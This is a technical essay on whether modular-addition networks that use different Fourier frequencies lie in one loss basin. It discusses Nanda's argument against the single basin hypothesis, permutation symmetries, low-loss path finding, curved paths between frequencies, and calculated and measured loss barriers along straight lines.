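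During training, the frequencies within a unit compete. The cosine of a frequency's misalignment controls how fast its magnitude grows, and the sine controls how fast its phases turn towards alignment. A nearly aligned frequency can therefore grow immediately, while a badly misaligned one must first turn. Growth also speeds up as the magnitude increases, so a small early lead becomes a large one. The frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the unit. He and colleagues prove this for squaring units with small initial weights, where the units barely affect one another early in training. When they held back a quarter of the questions for testing, weight decay later removed what remained of the other frequencies.

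Random starting weights favour no frequency over any other, so chance determines which one each unit learns, and a different seed gives a unit a different frequency. This does not fully explain why a whole transformer ends up with only about five frequencies. In the network that He and colleagues analyse, each unit has its own input weights and can settle on a frequency independently. In a transformer, all the units in the MLP layer depend on the same embedding, so if a frequency fades from the embedding, none of them can use it.

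There is some evidence that the starting weights matter in these embeddings too. In the comments under his post with Lieberum, Nanda cites an observation by Eric Michaud. The two main directions of the trained embedding arrange the numbers in a circle, and the initial embedding already looks roughly circular when projected onto the same directions. Nanda considered this his favourite evidence that training amplifies structure already present in the random weights, though he thought the overall evidence for this explanation over its rivals was fairly weak.

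In the simpler networks, different seeds need not lead to different sets of frequencies, because a network may use every frequency. The 512 units that He and colleagues trained covered all 11 frequencies, with about 46 units for each. Nanda and Lieberum also found a cluster for every frequency, with three to seven units in each, in a plain network with 256 hidden units. He and colleagues found that, in wide networks, the phases within each cluster were spread evenly and the magnitudes were nearly equal. A permutation could then match most units in one network to units in another with the same frequency and a similar phase, as the single basin hypothesis would predict. The case against the hypothesis therefore depends on networks that use only a few of the available frequencies, as the transformer does.

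### Nanda's argument

Nanda made the argument against the hypothesis in a comment on the post he and Lieberum published on 15 August 2022. A reader with the username rpglover64 had remarked that the work seemed "tangentially related to the single basin hypothesis", without saying what the phrase meant. Nanda replied that he considered the result "a clear disproof" of the hypothesis "in this specific case", but that the hypothesis could still be mostly true for other problems.

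He reasoned that modular addition has a solution for each of the 56 frequencies. These solutions are analogous but fairly far apart in weight space, and permuting the weights cannot turn one into another. For example, he said that an embedding that picks up cos(5x) has totally different weights from one that picks up cos(18x), and that getting from one to the other would take a significant non-linear rearrangement.

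Nanda considers permutations and finds them insufficient, so he evidently took the hypothesis to be that solutions share a basin after permutation. He is therefore arguing against claims (b) and (c), the pairwise and collective versions. His argument does not address claim (a), that some low-loss path joins any two solutions, because a long, winding path can connect solutions that are far apart.

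The transformer in the paper combined five frequencies, so saying there is one solution per frequency is a simplification. The argument still holds, because there are far more possible combinations than single frequencies, and two networks that share only some of their frequencies still differ.

Unlike the counterexample that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand, the modular addition networks come from ordinary training. The original conjecture concerns SGD, whereas Nanda and colleagues used AdamW on all the training data at once. But Ainsworth and colleagues themselves tested networks trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, so excluding networks trained with AdamW would look like special pleading. A defender of the conjecture could more plausibly argue that the networks are too narrow, because the conjecture requires sufficient width without specifying it, and plain networks with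 a few hundred units already use every frequency.

### What a permutation cannot change

Part of Nanda's argument can be proved. Let W be the embedding of a network, a matrix with one row for each of its d hidden coordinates and one column for each of the p numbers. To find how much of frequency k it contains, multiply each column by the value of the wave at that number and add up the columns:

u = Σ W(a) cos(2πka/p) and v = Σ W(a) sin(2πka/p)

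Here W(a) is the column for the number a, and the sums run over all p numbers. The vectors u and v each have d entries, and their norms measure the strength of frequency k. Nanda and colleagues found this strength to be negligible for all but six frequencies.

Permuting the hidden coordinates with a permutation P changes the embedding from W to PW, so each column W(a) becomes PW(a). Because P multiplies every column, it can be taken outside the sum, and u and v become Pu and Pv. These contain the same values in a different order, so their lengths don't change. Every frequency therefore keeps its strength, and a network that uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 still uses them after any permutation.

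The proof also works for rotations, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. So rotating the residual stream can't give two modular addition networks the same frequencies, although it did remove the barriers between the Vision Transformers of Theus and colleagues.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied allows an even wider class of changes. It has no layer normalisation, so any invertible matrix M can act on its residual stream if the other weights change to compensate. M can stretch u and v, so the strengths may change. But Mu is zero only if u is zero, so M cannot introduce an absent frequency. In a real network, the unused frequencies are very weak but not exactly zero, and an extreme M could magnify them until they looked substantial. The compensating weights would then shrink them again before they reached the output.

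A more general argument doesn't depend on the embedding. A symmetry of a network, by definition, leaves its outputs unchanged for every input. If the logits of one network contain waves of frequency 14 and those of another do not, the two networks give different outputs, so no symmetry of any kind can turn one into the other. (Relabelling the numbers can, but that changes which question each input stands for and is not a reordering of hidden units.)

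If networks A and B have no frequencies in common, their embeddings remain far enough apart that every row of A's has a dot product of zero with every row of B's. Each row of A's embedding is a sum of waves at A's frequencies, and each row of B's is a sum of waves at B's frequencies. When two waves of different frequencies are multiplied number by number over a full set of p numbers, the products add up to zero.

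Weight matching looks for the permutation that makes such products as large as possible. For these two embeddings, it would find that all permutations score zero, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Under every permutation and every rotation, the squared distance between the embeddings equals the sum of their squared sizes:

‖W_A − PW_B‖² = ‖W_A‖² + ‖W_B‖²

If both embeddings have size 1, they are always √2 (about 1.41) apart. In a trained network, traces of unused frequencies make these results approximate. Weight matching can also align any frequency that the two networks share.

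Nanda was therefore right that the solutions are far apart and that no permutation turns one into another.

### Why distance alone does not establish a barrier

The hypothesis requires only that permutations remove the barrier between two solutions, not that they turn one into the other. Ainsworth and colleagues found a zero barrier between the widest ResNets, even though independently trained image classifiers aren't permuted copies of each other either. Almost any pair of trained networks would refute the hypothesis if it required an exact match.

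A large distance between two networks' weights also isn't enough to show that they lie in separate basins. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching can remove most of the loss barrier between two networks while barely bringing their weights closer together, and the same could in principle be true of two modular addition networks.

Performance along that line depends on how well the network works with both sets of frequencies at reduced strength, and there are two reasons to expect it to work poorly. Unless the two networks have clusters in common, any permutation must pair hidden units of one frequency with hidden units of another, so an averaged unit receives a mixture of waves, much as in the handmade counterexample. The algorithm also depends on multiplying waves together, and halving both waves reduces their product to a quarter.

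But mixing frequencies is not harmful in itself. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed already adds up five of them, and a network with ten could add just as well. The argument about pairing could also fail if a permutation matched the active units of one network with nearly idle units of the other, since each cluster might then survive the averaging in weakened form. The network they studied has little room for this, because 433 of its 512 units are devoted to single frequencies, but a wider network might have more. Nanda neither calculates nor measures the loss between two such networks in his comment, so his "clear disproof" does not establish that different frequencies lead to a loss barrier.

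## A third view: one connected region, reached by curved paths

According to claim (a), two modular addition networks with different frequencies can belong to one region of low loss even if the straight line between them crosses a high barrier, because a curved path can go around it. People who hold this view accept that the region is not convex and that straight lines between its points often leave it. They don't permute the neurons of either network, because their paths connect the networks as trained.

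### Bending the straight line

Two groups reported such paths between image classifiers in 2018. Draxler and colleagues used a method they called AutoNEB, which started from the straight line between two networks and gradually bent it, training the points on it until they all had low loss. Garipov and colleagues fixed the two ends of a Bézier curve, a smooth curve shaped by a few control points, and trained its shape to keep the loss low along it.

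Both methods may be less reliable than their reputation suggests. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10 with its developers' settings. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with about 0.03 in the original AutoNEB paper and about 2.3 for an untrained network.

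The problem with the Bézier curves was that the training script Garipov and colleagues published uses the same random seed by default, so two networks trained with it start from identical weights. When Tian and colleagues trained such a pair, the cosine similarity between corresponding layers was between 0.45 and 0.98, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. For networks trained from different seeds, the similarity was close to zero, and the loss on a curve between two of them exceeded 1.15.

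These tests come from the developers of a competing method, and a default setting in published code doesn't prove that the 2018 experiments used it. Still, the tests are a reason not to rest the case for a single region on the 2018 results alone.

### Moving one layer at a time

The competing method, low-loss path finding, walks from network A to network B in many small steps and retrains after each one. It builds on an earlier finding that two networks with a barrier between them may have none if only one layer changes at a time. Each iteration has four steps:

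1. Move the weights of the chosen layers slightly towards their values in B.
2. Rescale those layers. Mixing two unrelated sets of weights shrinks them (halfway between two independent layers of equal variance, the variance is half as large), and shrunken weights are hard to train. The algorithm therefore stretches each layer's weights around their mean until they have the same variance as in A.
3. Train the network until its loss falls below a threshold or it reaches a limit on training steps.
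4. Rescale again, because training may have changed the variance. The result is the next point on the path.

Since the weights in a layer average roughly zero, fixing their variance keeps the layer at a fixed distance from the origin. Tian and colleagues call the set of points at that distance a variance sphere. Networks trained with the same settings end up on nearly the same spheres. If B was trained with stronger weight decay than A, B's spheres are smaller, and a second procedure first moves A towards the origin until its spheres are the same size as B's.

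The algorithm depends most on the order of the layers and on retraining. It usually starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones in stages. Moving every layer at once works for a small network on handwritten digits, but on ResNet-18 the walk reaches the barrier and stalls. Without retraining, the loss rises above 4. Rescaling matters less, since leaving it out raises the highest loss from about 0.04 to about 0.2.

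Tian and colleagues connected at least ten pairs of networks for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, with training loss below 0.1 throughout. After further tuning, the loss on one ResNet-18 path never exceeded 0.006. The algorithm produces a list of separate points, so for some networks they also measured the loss at 50 places between each point and the next. It stayed low there too. Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 paths, so networks along a path can get worse on new images even while training loss stays low.

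The method also works outside classification, although the evidence is more limited. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected one pair of diffusion models, which generate images from noise, and one pair of NanoCLIP models, which match images with captions. They had to design a new layer order for each architecture and change the optimiser, and several layers did not quite reach their target weights.

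### Ten paths between modular addition networks

Tian and colleagues applied the method to modular addition with p = 97 in their paper on grokking. They used a two-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 hidden units in each layer, trained with AdamW and no weight decay. In each of ten trials, they trained a new pair of networks from independent random starts and searched for a path between them.

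The search moved the embedding first, then the first layer, the second layer and finally the output weights. Within each layer, it moved the attention heads one at a time, then the MLP. Each phase had 400 small moves. After each move, the search retrained on all 9,409 questions for up to 400 rounds to bring the loss down to 0.001.

Along the paths, loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%, with little variation between trials. At that accuracy, a network gets at most 14 of the 9,409 questions wrong. A network that guessed would have a loss of ln 97, or about 4.57, which is roughly 3,000 times the 0.0015 bound.

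These ten paths are the evidence for the conjecture of a single path-connected region. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they support the conjecture but don't prove it. If 26% of all pairs were impossible to connect, ten random pairs would still all succeed about 5% of the time. The ten trials could therefore have missed a separate region containing up to about 15% of trained networks.

The conjecture also covers more than the trials sampled, because it includes every set of weights below the limit, even those that training would never reach. The limit is fairly loose. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed had a test loss about 6,000 times lower, and regions that are separate under a strict limit can merge under a looser one. Tian and colleagues also report measurements between neighbouring points on the paths for some image classifiers, but not for modular addition. The steps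 are small, so a hidden barrier seems unlikely, but it would be easy to check.

### Whether the paths cross between frequencies

These paths don't contradict Nanda's argument, which leaves claim (a) open. They might contradict a stronger reading of it, in which two networks can be connected only if they use the same frequencies.

Tian and colleagues do not report the frequencies of the networks they connected. If each network used only a few, ten random pairs would almost certainly include many with different sets, because with p = 97 there are 48 distinct frequencies and 1,712,304 ways to choose five of them. All ten pairs were connected, which would be close to impossible if networks with different sets lay in disconnected regions.

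The more serious doubt is whether these networks used only a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 1, and He and colleagues found in their simpler networks that weight decay removes the traces of unused frequencies. Without weight decay, a network might keep traces of all 48. Two such networks would differ in how strongly they use each frequency, and a path between them would only need to strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

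There is one piece of evidence against this. Tian and colleagues plotted the Fourier components of the hidden-to-logit weights in a network that had grokked under the same training settings. A few frequencies stood out, much more clearly than in a network that had failed to grok. This suggests that networks can become sparse in frequency even without weight decay. But the plot covers a single network from a different experiment, and it doesn't show how small the other frequencies were in the connected pairs.

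Memorisation is another complication, because the low-loss region contains every network with a low loss on the full table, however it produces the answers. The search retrains on the full table, so a path could lead from one set of frequencies to another through networks that have memorised some of the answers. Claim (a) would still hold, but the path would provide little evidence about whether one Fourier solution can turn smoothly into another. Measuring the frequencies at each point on the ten paths would answer both questions.

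### How a path can replace one frequency with another

There is a good theoretical reason to expect that different frequencies don't block a curved path, at least if the networks have units to spare. Take a network with one hidden layer, like those that He and colleagues studied. Suppose that network A uses frequency 5 in the first half of its units, and network B uses frequency 18 in the second half. The other units in each network are idle, meaning that their output weights are zero. Three straight segments lead from A to B:

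1. Change the input weights of A's idle units to the values they have in B. The output stays the same because these units don't yet contribute to it.
2. Reduce the output weights of the frequency 5 units to zero while raising those of the frequency 18 units from zero to their values in B.
3. Change the input weights of the first half, which is now idle, to their values in B.

Only the second segment changes the output. At a fraction t of the way along it, the logits are exactly (1 − t) times A's logits plus t times B's. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss is at most (1 − t) times A's loss plus t times B's. The loss along the path therefore never exceeds that of the worse network. If both clusters occupy the same units, an extra stage can first copy one of them into idle units.

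The path works because it never mixes two frequencies within an active unit. Both clusters stay intact, and only their contributions to the answer change. Building such a path is harder in a transformer because its hidden units share an embedding, and the one Nanda and colleagues studied had few idle units. But units with the same frequency compute similar functions, so merging some of them might free enough units for the path.

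Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves a theorem using a similar idea, building on a 2017 proof by Freeman and Bruna. When a network has many hidden units, some of them must respond to their inputs in nearly the same way. The proof merges these units, which changes the output only slightly, and uses the freed ones to build a small reference network. It then shifts the output weights to the reference network, as in the second segment above. Since the same steps work from either end, a path through the reference network connects any two networks.

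The theorem covers networks with n inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), a single output and no biases. Each unit's vector of input weights must have a length of at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the output weights. The rest of the loss must be convex in the output and must not change faster than some fixed rate, which allows cross-entropy but rules out squared error.

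Now choose any loss level λ above the best value that such networks can approach as they grow wider. For n ≥ 2 and sufficiently large m, some path joins any two networks at or below λ without rising above

λ + C m^(−1/(n − 1))

where the constant C doesn't depend on which two networks they are. With one input and at least four units, the path never has to rise above λ at all.

With two inputs, doubling the width halves the allowance above λ, but the guarantee is extremely weak when there are many inputs. Modular addition with p = 97 needs 194 inputs if each possible value of a and b has its own input, so halving the allowance would take 2^193 times as many units. The task also needs 97 outputs, and the theorem covers only networks with one.

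Baturin notes that the rate can be too pessimistic if the units occupy only a small part of the space of possible directions. Modular addition might be such a case. Units that each use a single frequency differ only in frequency, phase and magnitude, so a network would need far fewer of them before some were nearly alike. But the proof would then need an assumption about every network in the region, including those that don't use frequencies.

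Baturin also compared paths numerically, using networks with one, two or four inputs. For 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden units, the paths found by the better of two methods never rose more than 0.000017 above the chosen level, while straight lines between the same pairs rose by 0.0027 to 0.0955. The results were weaker with cross-entropy, where the best path found for one pair rose by about 0.10, or 80% of the level itself. The search may simply have missed a better path.

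### Curves built from symmetries

Another way to construct a path is to use a network's continuous symmetries. Suppose network B differs from A only in one ReLU unit, whose incoming weights are 100 times as large and whose outgoing weights are 100 times as small. Multiplying A's incoming weights to that unit by 100^t and its outgoing weights by 100^(−t), with t running from 0 to 1, traces a curve from A to B. The two factors always cancel, so the loss is constant along this curve. Halfway along the straight line, however, the factors are 50.5 and 0.505, so the unit contributes 25.5 times as much as it does in A or B.

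*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* gives a formula for such curves that works for many continuous symmetries. It also proves that rescaling can make the barrier on the straight line between two solutions arbitrarily high, even when both are in the same connected region.

The barrier is low if the connecting curve is nearly straight. When a constant-loss curve joins two networks a distance d apart and its curvature never exceeds κ, the straight line between them stays within about κd²/8 of the constant-loss set, provided κd is small. If the loss also changes at a limited rate, the barrier must be small. This is why bringing two networks closer together by permutation can help, though it doesn't help with the embeddings of two modular addition networks that share no frequencies.

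The curves join only networks related by a symmetry, so they don't connect one frequency to another. The paper extends the method to approximate symmetries, which may change the output, but its bound on that change is as large as the output.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about claim (a). In a linear network with l layers of invertible square matrices, the zero-loss weights form 2^(l − 1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. Adding a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past it, reduces the number of pieces from four to three in a three-layer network with one unit per layer. Transformers have skip connections but differ from linear networks in many other ways, and no theorem here settles whether their low-loss regions are connected.

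### Memorising and generalising in one region

Grokking may be an example of a network changing its algorithm without leaving a low-loss region, as the LessWrong post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues. During grokking, the network goes from memorising the training questions to using a general method of addition while its training loss is already low. Networks with quite different algorithms can therefore lie in what looks like a single basin. A commenter replied that if the circuitry is different, the basin is different too.

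Much of this disagreement is about the word "basin". If a basin consists of networks with the same circuitry, the commenter is right by definition, and a low-loss path can lead from one basin into another. But then the loss alone does not determine where a basin ends. Neither argument shows that the memorising and generalising networks share a basin in the strict sense, which would require low loss along the straight line between them.

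Tian and colleagues describe grokking much as the post does. In their account, training first brings the network into the low-loss region for the training questions. The network then keeps moving inside that region until it reaches the part that overlaps with the low-loss region for the validation questions.

However, the training loss in the grokking experiment spiked repeatedly, so the training run isn't a perfect low-loss path. The network may have left the region briefly and returned. A smoother path might exist nearby, but the run alone doesn't prove that.

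The example is also less relevant to Nanda's argument than it first appears, because a network that has only memorised the training questions lies outside the region that claim (a) describes. In addition, grokking takes a network from memorisation to one set of frequencies, not from one set of frequencies to another.

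## Does a straight line between two frequencies cross a loss barrier?

No one appears to have published a measurement that answers this question. It would require two grokked networks with known, different key frequencies, and the loss along the straight line between them before and after permutation. The experiment would take little compute, since one grokking run takes Tian and colleagues about 25 minutes on a single graphics card. Two studies come close to this measurement, and algebra gives an answer for a simple enough network.

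### Two near misses

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, measured linear barriers on modular addition. They copied a network partway through training, briefly raised or lowered the copy's weight decay, and let both versions train until they grokked. They took each network's weights from when it first reached 95% test accuracy and measured the test loss at 51 points on the line between them. The later they made the change, the closer the barrier came to zero, and on modular addition it was already low for fairly early changes. Lin and Wang do not report the networks' frequencies, but the two may well have had the same ones, because they shared a random start and much of their training.

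Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, trained small transformers from different random seeds on addition or multiplication modulo 59. Before they grokked the task, he blended the direction of one network's weight vector with that of another, then continued training and recorded the frequencies. The final network nearly always resembled one of the two originals. As he shifted the blend from one original to the other in steps of a quarter, more than 80% of the change in frequencies happened, on average, within a single step. Further training therefore tends to lead to one of two sets of frequencies. Truong did not measure a loss barrier, so the experiment doesn't show how well a blend of two finished networks would perform without further training.

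### A network simple enough to calculate

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found weights that solve modular addition in a network with one hidden layer, no biases and an activation function that squares its input. Each hidden unit has a frequency k, which sets w = 2πk/p, and two random phases φ₁ and φ₂. Its weights are three waves:

- cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number, a
- cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number, b
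- cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) for each possible answer c

The output phase cancels the shift from the input phases, as in the squaring units that He and colleagues studied. One part of the unit's contribution is therefore ½cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the right answer. Every other part contains a random phase, so they largely cancel when the network sums many units.

Gromov's solution uses all the frequencies at once, but the cancellation works separately for each frequency, so the same construction also gives a network with only one. That network doesn't need many units if the phases are well chosen. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) constructs an exact solution for odd p with at most 4p hidden units, in blocks of eight units per frequency.

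Gromov also trained networks of this kind and found waves close to those in his formula. The output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, and units with the same frequency had roughly random phases.

### The loss along the line

The following calculation applies the definition of the loss barrier to two networks of Gromov's type, A and B, with different frequencies. It does not come from a published source.

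For a given question and answer, let h_A be the input that a hidden unit receives in network A, and o_A its output weight. The unit contributes o_A h_A² to the answer's logit. At a fraction λ of the way from A to B, it contributes

[(1 − λ)o_A + λo_B] × [(1 − λ)h_A + λh_B]²

Multiplying this out gives a term from A alone, (1 − λ)³ o_A h_A², a term from B alone, λ³ o_B h_B², and four kinds of mixed term: o_B h_A², o_A h_A h_B, o_A h_B² and o_B h_A h_B.

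The mixed terms disappear in two situations. In the first, A and B use different hidden units and every unused unit has zero weights, so each mixed term contains a zero. In the second, the networks use the same units but with independent random phases. Each mixed term contains exactly one factor from one of the two networks. That factor is a wave, or a sum of two waves, with a random phase unrelated to anything else in the term, so the term averages to zero over many units.

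If f_A and f_B are the logits of the two networks, the logits on the line are therefore

(1 − λ)³ f_A + λ³ f_B

exactly in the first situation and on average in the second. Both parts peak at the right answer, so the network on the line gets every question right. But its logits are smaller. At the midpoint, each part has shrunk to an eighth of its original size, and the network is much less confident.

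In this example, p = 7, A has frequency 1, B has frequency 2, and both have waves of height 20. Each network alone gives the right answer a logit 7.53 higher than the next-highest logits. The last column of the table shows the loss after dividing the logits by (1 − λ)³ + λ³, which turns them into a weighted average of f_A and f_B.

| λ | Share of f_A | Share of f_B | Lead of the right answer | Loss | Loss after rescaling |
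|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.53 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.047 | 3.11 | 0.086 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 4.00 | 0.043 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.69 | 0.030 | 0.329 | 3.61 | 0.053 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.53 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The loss has two humps along the line, and the higher one gives a barrier of about 0.085, while the accuracy barrier is zero. The loss barrier is about 80 times the loss at either end, but small compared with the loss of 1.95 that a network would get by guessing.

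Rescaling removes the loss barrier completely, and not only in this example. Because cross-entropy is convex, the loss of the weighted average is never higher than that of the worse network, as on the curved path from one frequency to another. In this example, it is far below that of either network because the two frequencies favour different wrong answers.

### How the size of the barrier varies

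Doubling the height of the waves from 20 to 40 lowers the highest loss on the line from 0.086 to about 0.004, because a more confident network's logits can shrink further before its loss rises much.

For larger moduli, the results differ greatly depending on how many frequencies each network uses. Suppose p = 113, A uses only frequency 14, and B uses only frequency 35. Both have waves of height 6,500, so the right answer has a lead of about 10 in each network. At the midpoint, each wave has shrunk to an eighth of its height, but the lead is about 36 because two frequencies produce a much larger lead than one. The loss on the line never exceeds about 0.0002.

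Now suppose A uses the five key frequencies of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, with waves of height 4.15, which again gives a lead of 10. B uses five other frequencies at the same height. At the midpoint, the right answer scores only about 5.2. The 112 wrong answers score slightly below zero on average, but together they receive about half of the probability. The loss there is about 0.7 for a typical choice of B's frequencies, whereas A's loss is below 0.006. Accuracy is still 100%, and rescaling still removes the barrier.

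This last pair has a substantial barrier by the usual definition, which uses loss, but none by a definition that uses accuracy. Nanda's argument against the single basin hypothesis would therefore hold for these two networks only under the loss definition, and only if no permutation gives a better line.

Two networks that use the same frequency can also have a high barrier before permutation, so a high barrier is not evidence that their frequencies differ. Suppose that, with p = 7, both networks use frequency 1 but have independent phases. The same formula applies, and the logits at the midpoint are a quarter of the original logits. The loss there is about 0.27, which is higher than for two different frequencies.

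The same-frequency and different-frequency cases differ only when one network's units are reordered. Pairing units by phase removes the barrier when the networks share a frequency and have enough units, but it would do harm when their frequencies differ. The mixed term o_B h_A² would then no longer average to zero and would add a wave that usually peaks at a wrong answer. The calculation doesn't rule out another permutation that lowers the barrier, but there is no obvious candidate.

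### Noise and other activation functions

When the networks share hidden units, the mixed terms cancel only on average, so a network of limited width has some noise left over. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured the effect of such noise on single networks that use all the frequencies, built from Gromov's formula with p = 97.

| Hidden units | Accuracy, squared activation | Accuracy, ReLU |
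|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

For two single-frequency networks with squared activations, the right answer's average score at the midpoint of the line between them is 0.125 per unit, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. In either network alone, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.03. The midpoint network therefore needs about three times as many units for the right answer to stand out equally well from the noise.

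The formula has cubes because the activations are squared. If A and B use different units, ReLU gives (1 − λ)² and λ² instead, because halving the input of a ReLU unit halves its output. With ReLU, the highest loss on the line in the p = 7 example would be only 0.006.

If ReLU networks share units but have independent random phases, the shares have no such simple form. On average, the logits are still a positive multiple of A's wave plus a positive multiple of B's, because averaging over B's phases replaces A's activation function with a smoother one that still curves upwards. A unit with such an activation function still produces a wave that peaks at the right answer. With enough width, ReLU networks should therefore stay accurate along the line too.

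When Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden units, the input weights were near-square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of cosines. The networks also used nearly every frequency, like the plain networks of He and colleagues, so a barrier between two of them would be weak evidence about what happens when the frequencies differ.

### Width without permutations

Experiments on image classifiers provide evidence for the same mechanism. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks without reordering any units. The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width until it came close to that of the original networks. Randomly reordering the units before averaging made little difference in the widest networks.

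The experiments used plain networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and the convolutional networks VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the midpoint barriers for the widest networks, averaged over three pairs, with accuracy barriers in percentage points.

| Network | Width | Accuracy barrier, no permutation | Loss barrier, no permutation | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, weight matching |
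|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.0 | −0.003 |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 0.056 | 4.9 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 0.066 | 7.0 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 0.087 | 5.1 | 0.173 |

These barriers are small, but two of the four accuracy barriers without permutation exceed the 2% cut-off that Frankle and colleagues used for linear mode connectivity. Weight matching gave a higher barrier than no permutation in three of the four cases, although the paper's appendix says it tends to lower the barrier at every width. The comparison is uncertain because there are only three pairs and they vary widely.

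All the loss barriers in the table are for rescaled logits, as the calculation for modular addition would suggest. Without rescaling, the averaged networks had clearly higher loss than the originals, even at the largest widths. Ito and colleagues chose the scaling factor using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%.

Their explanation closely resembles the formula for modular addition. If the two networks don't interfere with each other, the output of layer ℓ at a fraction λ of the way from A to B is (1 − λ)^ℓ times A's output plus λ^ℓ times B's. A plain network with three hidden layers has four layers of weights, so the midpoint network's logits are a sixteenth of the sum of A's and B's. The measured activations shrank exponentially with depth in the plain networks, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restored their size.

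Ito and colleagues prove the formula for networks without biases under two conditions. First, applying ReLU to a weighted sum of the two networks' inputs must give the same result as applying ReLU to each input and then taking the weighted sum. This holds if the networks rely on different units. Second, each layer of one network must give zero when applied to the activations of the other. In Gromov's network, the second condition corresponds to the mixed terms o_B h_A² and o_A h_B² averaging to zero.

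Both conditions came closer to holding as the networks grew wider. In a wide network, most units were nearly inactive, and the active units of two networks rarely overlapped. The averaged network could therefore contain both originals with little interference. This is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation for weight matching, in which the average works because matching makes the two networks similar.

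Kiss and colleagues observed a related effect in ResNet-20 networks aligned by weight matching. Close to one end of the line, the logits were roughly a constant multiple of the logits at that end. A constant factor can't change which logit is largest, so the small accuracy gain they found must come from deviations from that scaling.

Width alone did not remove the barriers. Ito and colleagues used a fairly strong weight decay of 0.003, and large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when they lowered it to 0.0001. Clear barriers also remained on every dataset except MNIST when they switched to an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss. They attribute the effect of weight decay to the number of large singular values, as they did for weight matching.

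### What to expect from a transformer

The transformers that learn only a few frequencies are much narrower than these classifiers. At 16 times the standard width, the plain networks had 8,192 units in each hidden layer. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed had 512 hidden units, most of them active, and only 128 embedding coordinates. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in magnitude, so A's and B's weights would each pick up a small part of the other's waves at every stage.

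The logits would probably also shrink much more. In that transformer, the main path from the numbers to the answer runs through six weight matrices: the embedding, two in the attention layer, two in the MLP layer and the output weights. The midpoint halves each network's weights, so if the two networks did not interfere at all, each one's contribution would be about 1/64 of its original size. A lead of 10 would fall to about 0.16, and the loss would be close to that of guessing. This estimate is rough because it ignores changes in the attention patterns. It also wouldn't apply to the transformer that Tian and colleagues used, which has layer normalisation after each attention and MLP step to restore the size of the activations.

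The transformer that Nanda had in mind would therefore probably show a high loss barrier. But this would be weak evidence that different frequencies are incompatible, since shrinking logits alone could produce it. The accuracy along the line and the loss after rescaling would be more informative, but the calculation does not predict either for so narrow a network.

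## Do networks with different frequencies count as different solutions?

A network's frequencies depend partly on how we label the numbers. We can take a grokked network for p = 7, double every input modulo 7, and read its score for 2c as the score for c. To add 3 and 5, we feed in 6 and 3 (since 10 − 7 = 3). The network computes 6 + 3 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Since 2 is double 1, we read the answer as 1, which is correct because 3 + 5 = 8 is 1 modulo 7. This works for every pair because doubling two numbers doubles their sum.

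We can also build the doubling into the weights by reordering the columns of the embedding and reordering the output weights to match. The resulting network has the same architecture and weight values but different frequencies.

### Renaming the numbers

For p = 113, any multiplier u from 1 to 112 works in the same way. After relabelling, the embedding column for a is the old column for ua. A wave cos(2πka/p) becomes cos(2πkua/p), so frequency k becomes frequency ku. Multiplying by 19 turns frequency 5 into 95, which is equivalent to frequency 18 running backwards (113 − 95 = 18).

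Nanda used frequencies 5 and 18 as his example of solutions with totally different weights. A frequency 5 embedding and its relabelled frequency 18 copy have the same columns in a different order. Reordering hidden units can't do this, because it reorders the rows instead.

Relabelling is a symmetry of the task, while reordering hidden units is a symmetry of the architecture. Relabelling changes the network's outputs, and it preserves the loss only because multiplying both inputs and their sum by u gives another correct sum. The loss stays exactly the same only if it covers all 12,769 pairs. If a network was trained on 30% of the pairs, its relabelled copy performs on those pairs as the original does on a different set, about 70% of which the original never saw in training. This hardly matters for a network that has grokked, but the copy of a network that had only memorised would fail on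 most of the training pairs.

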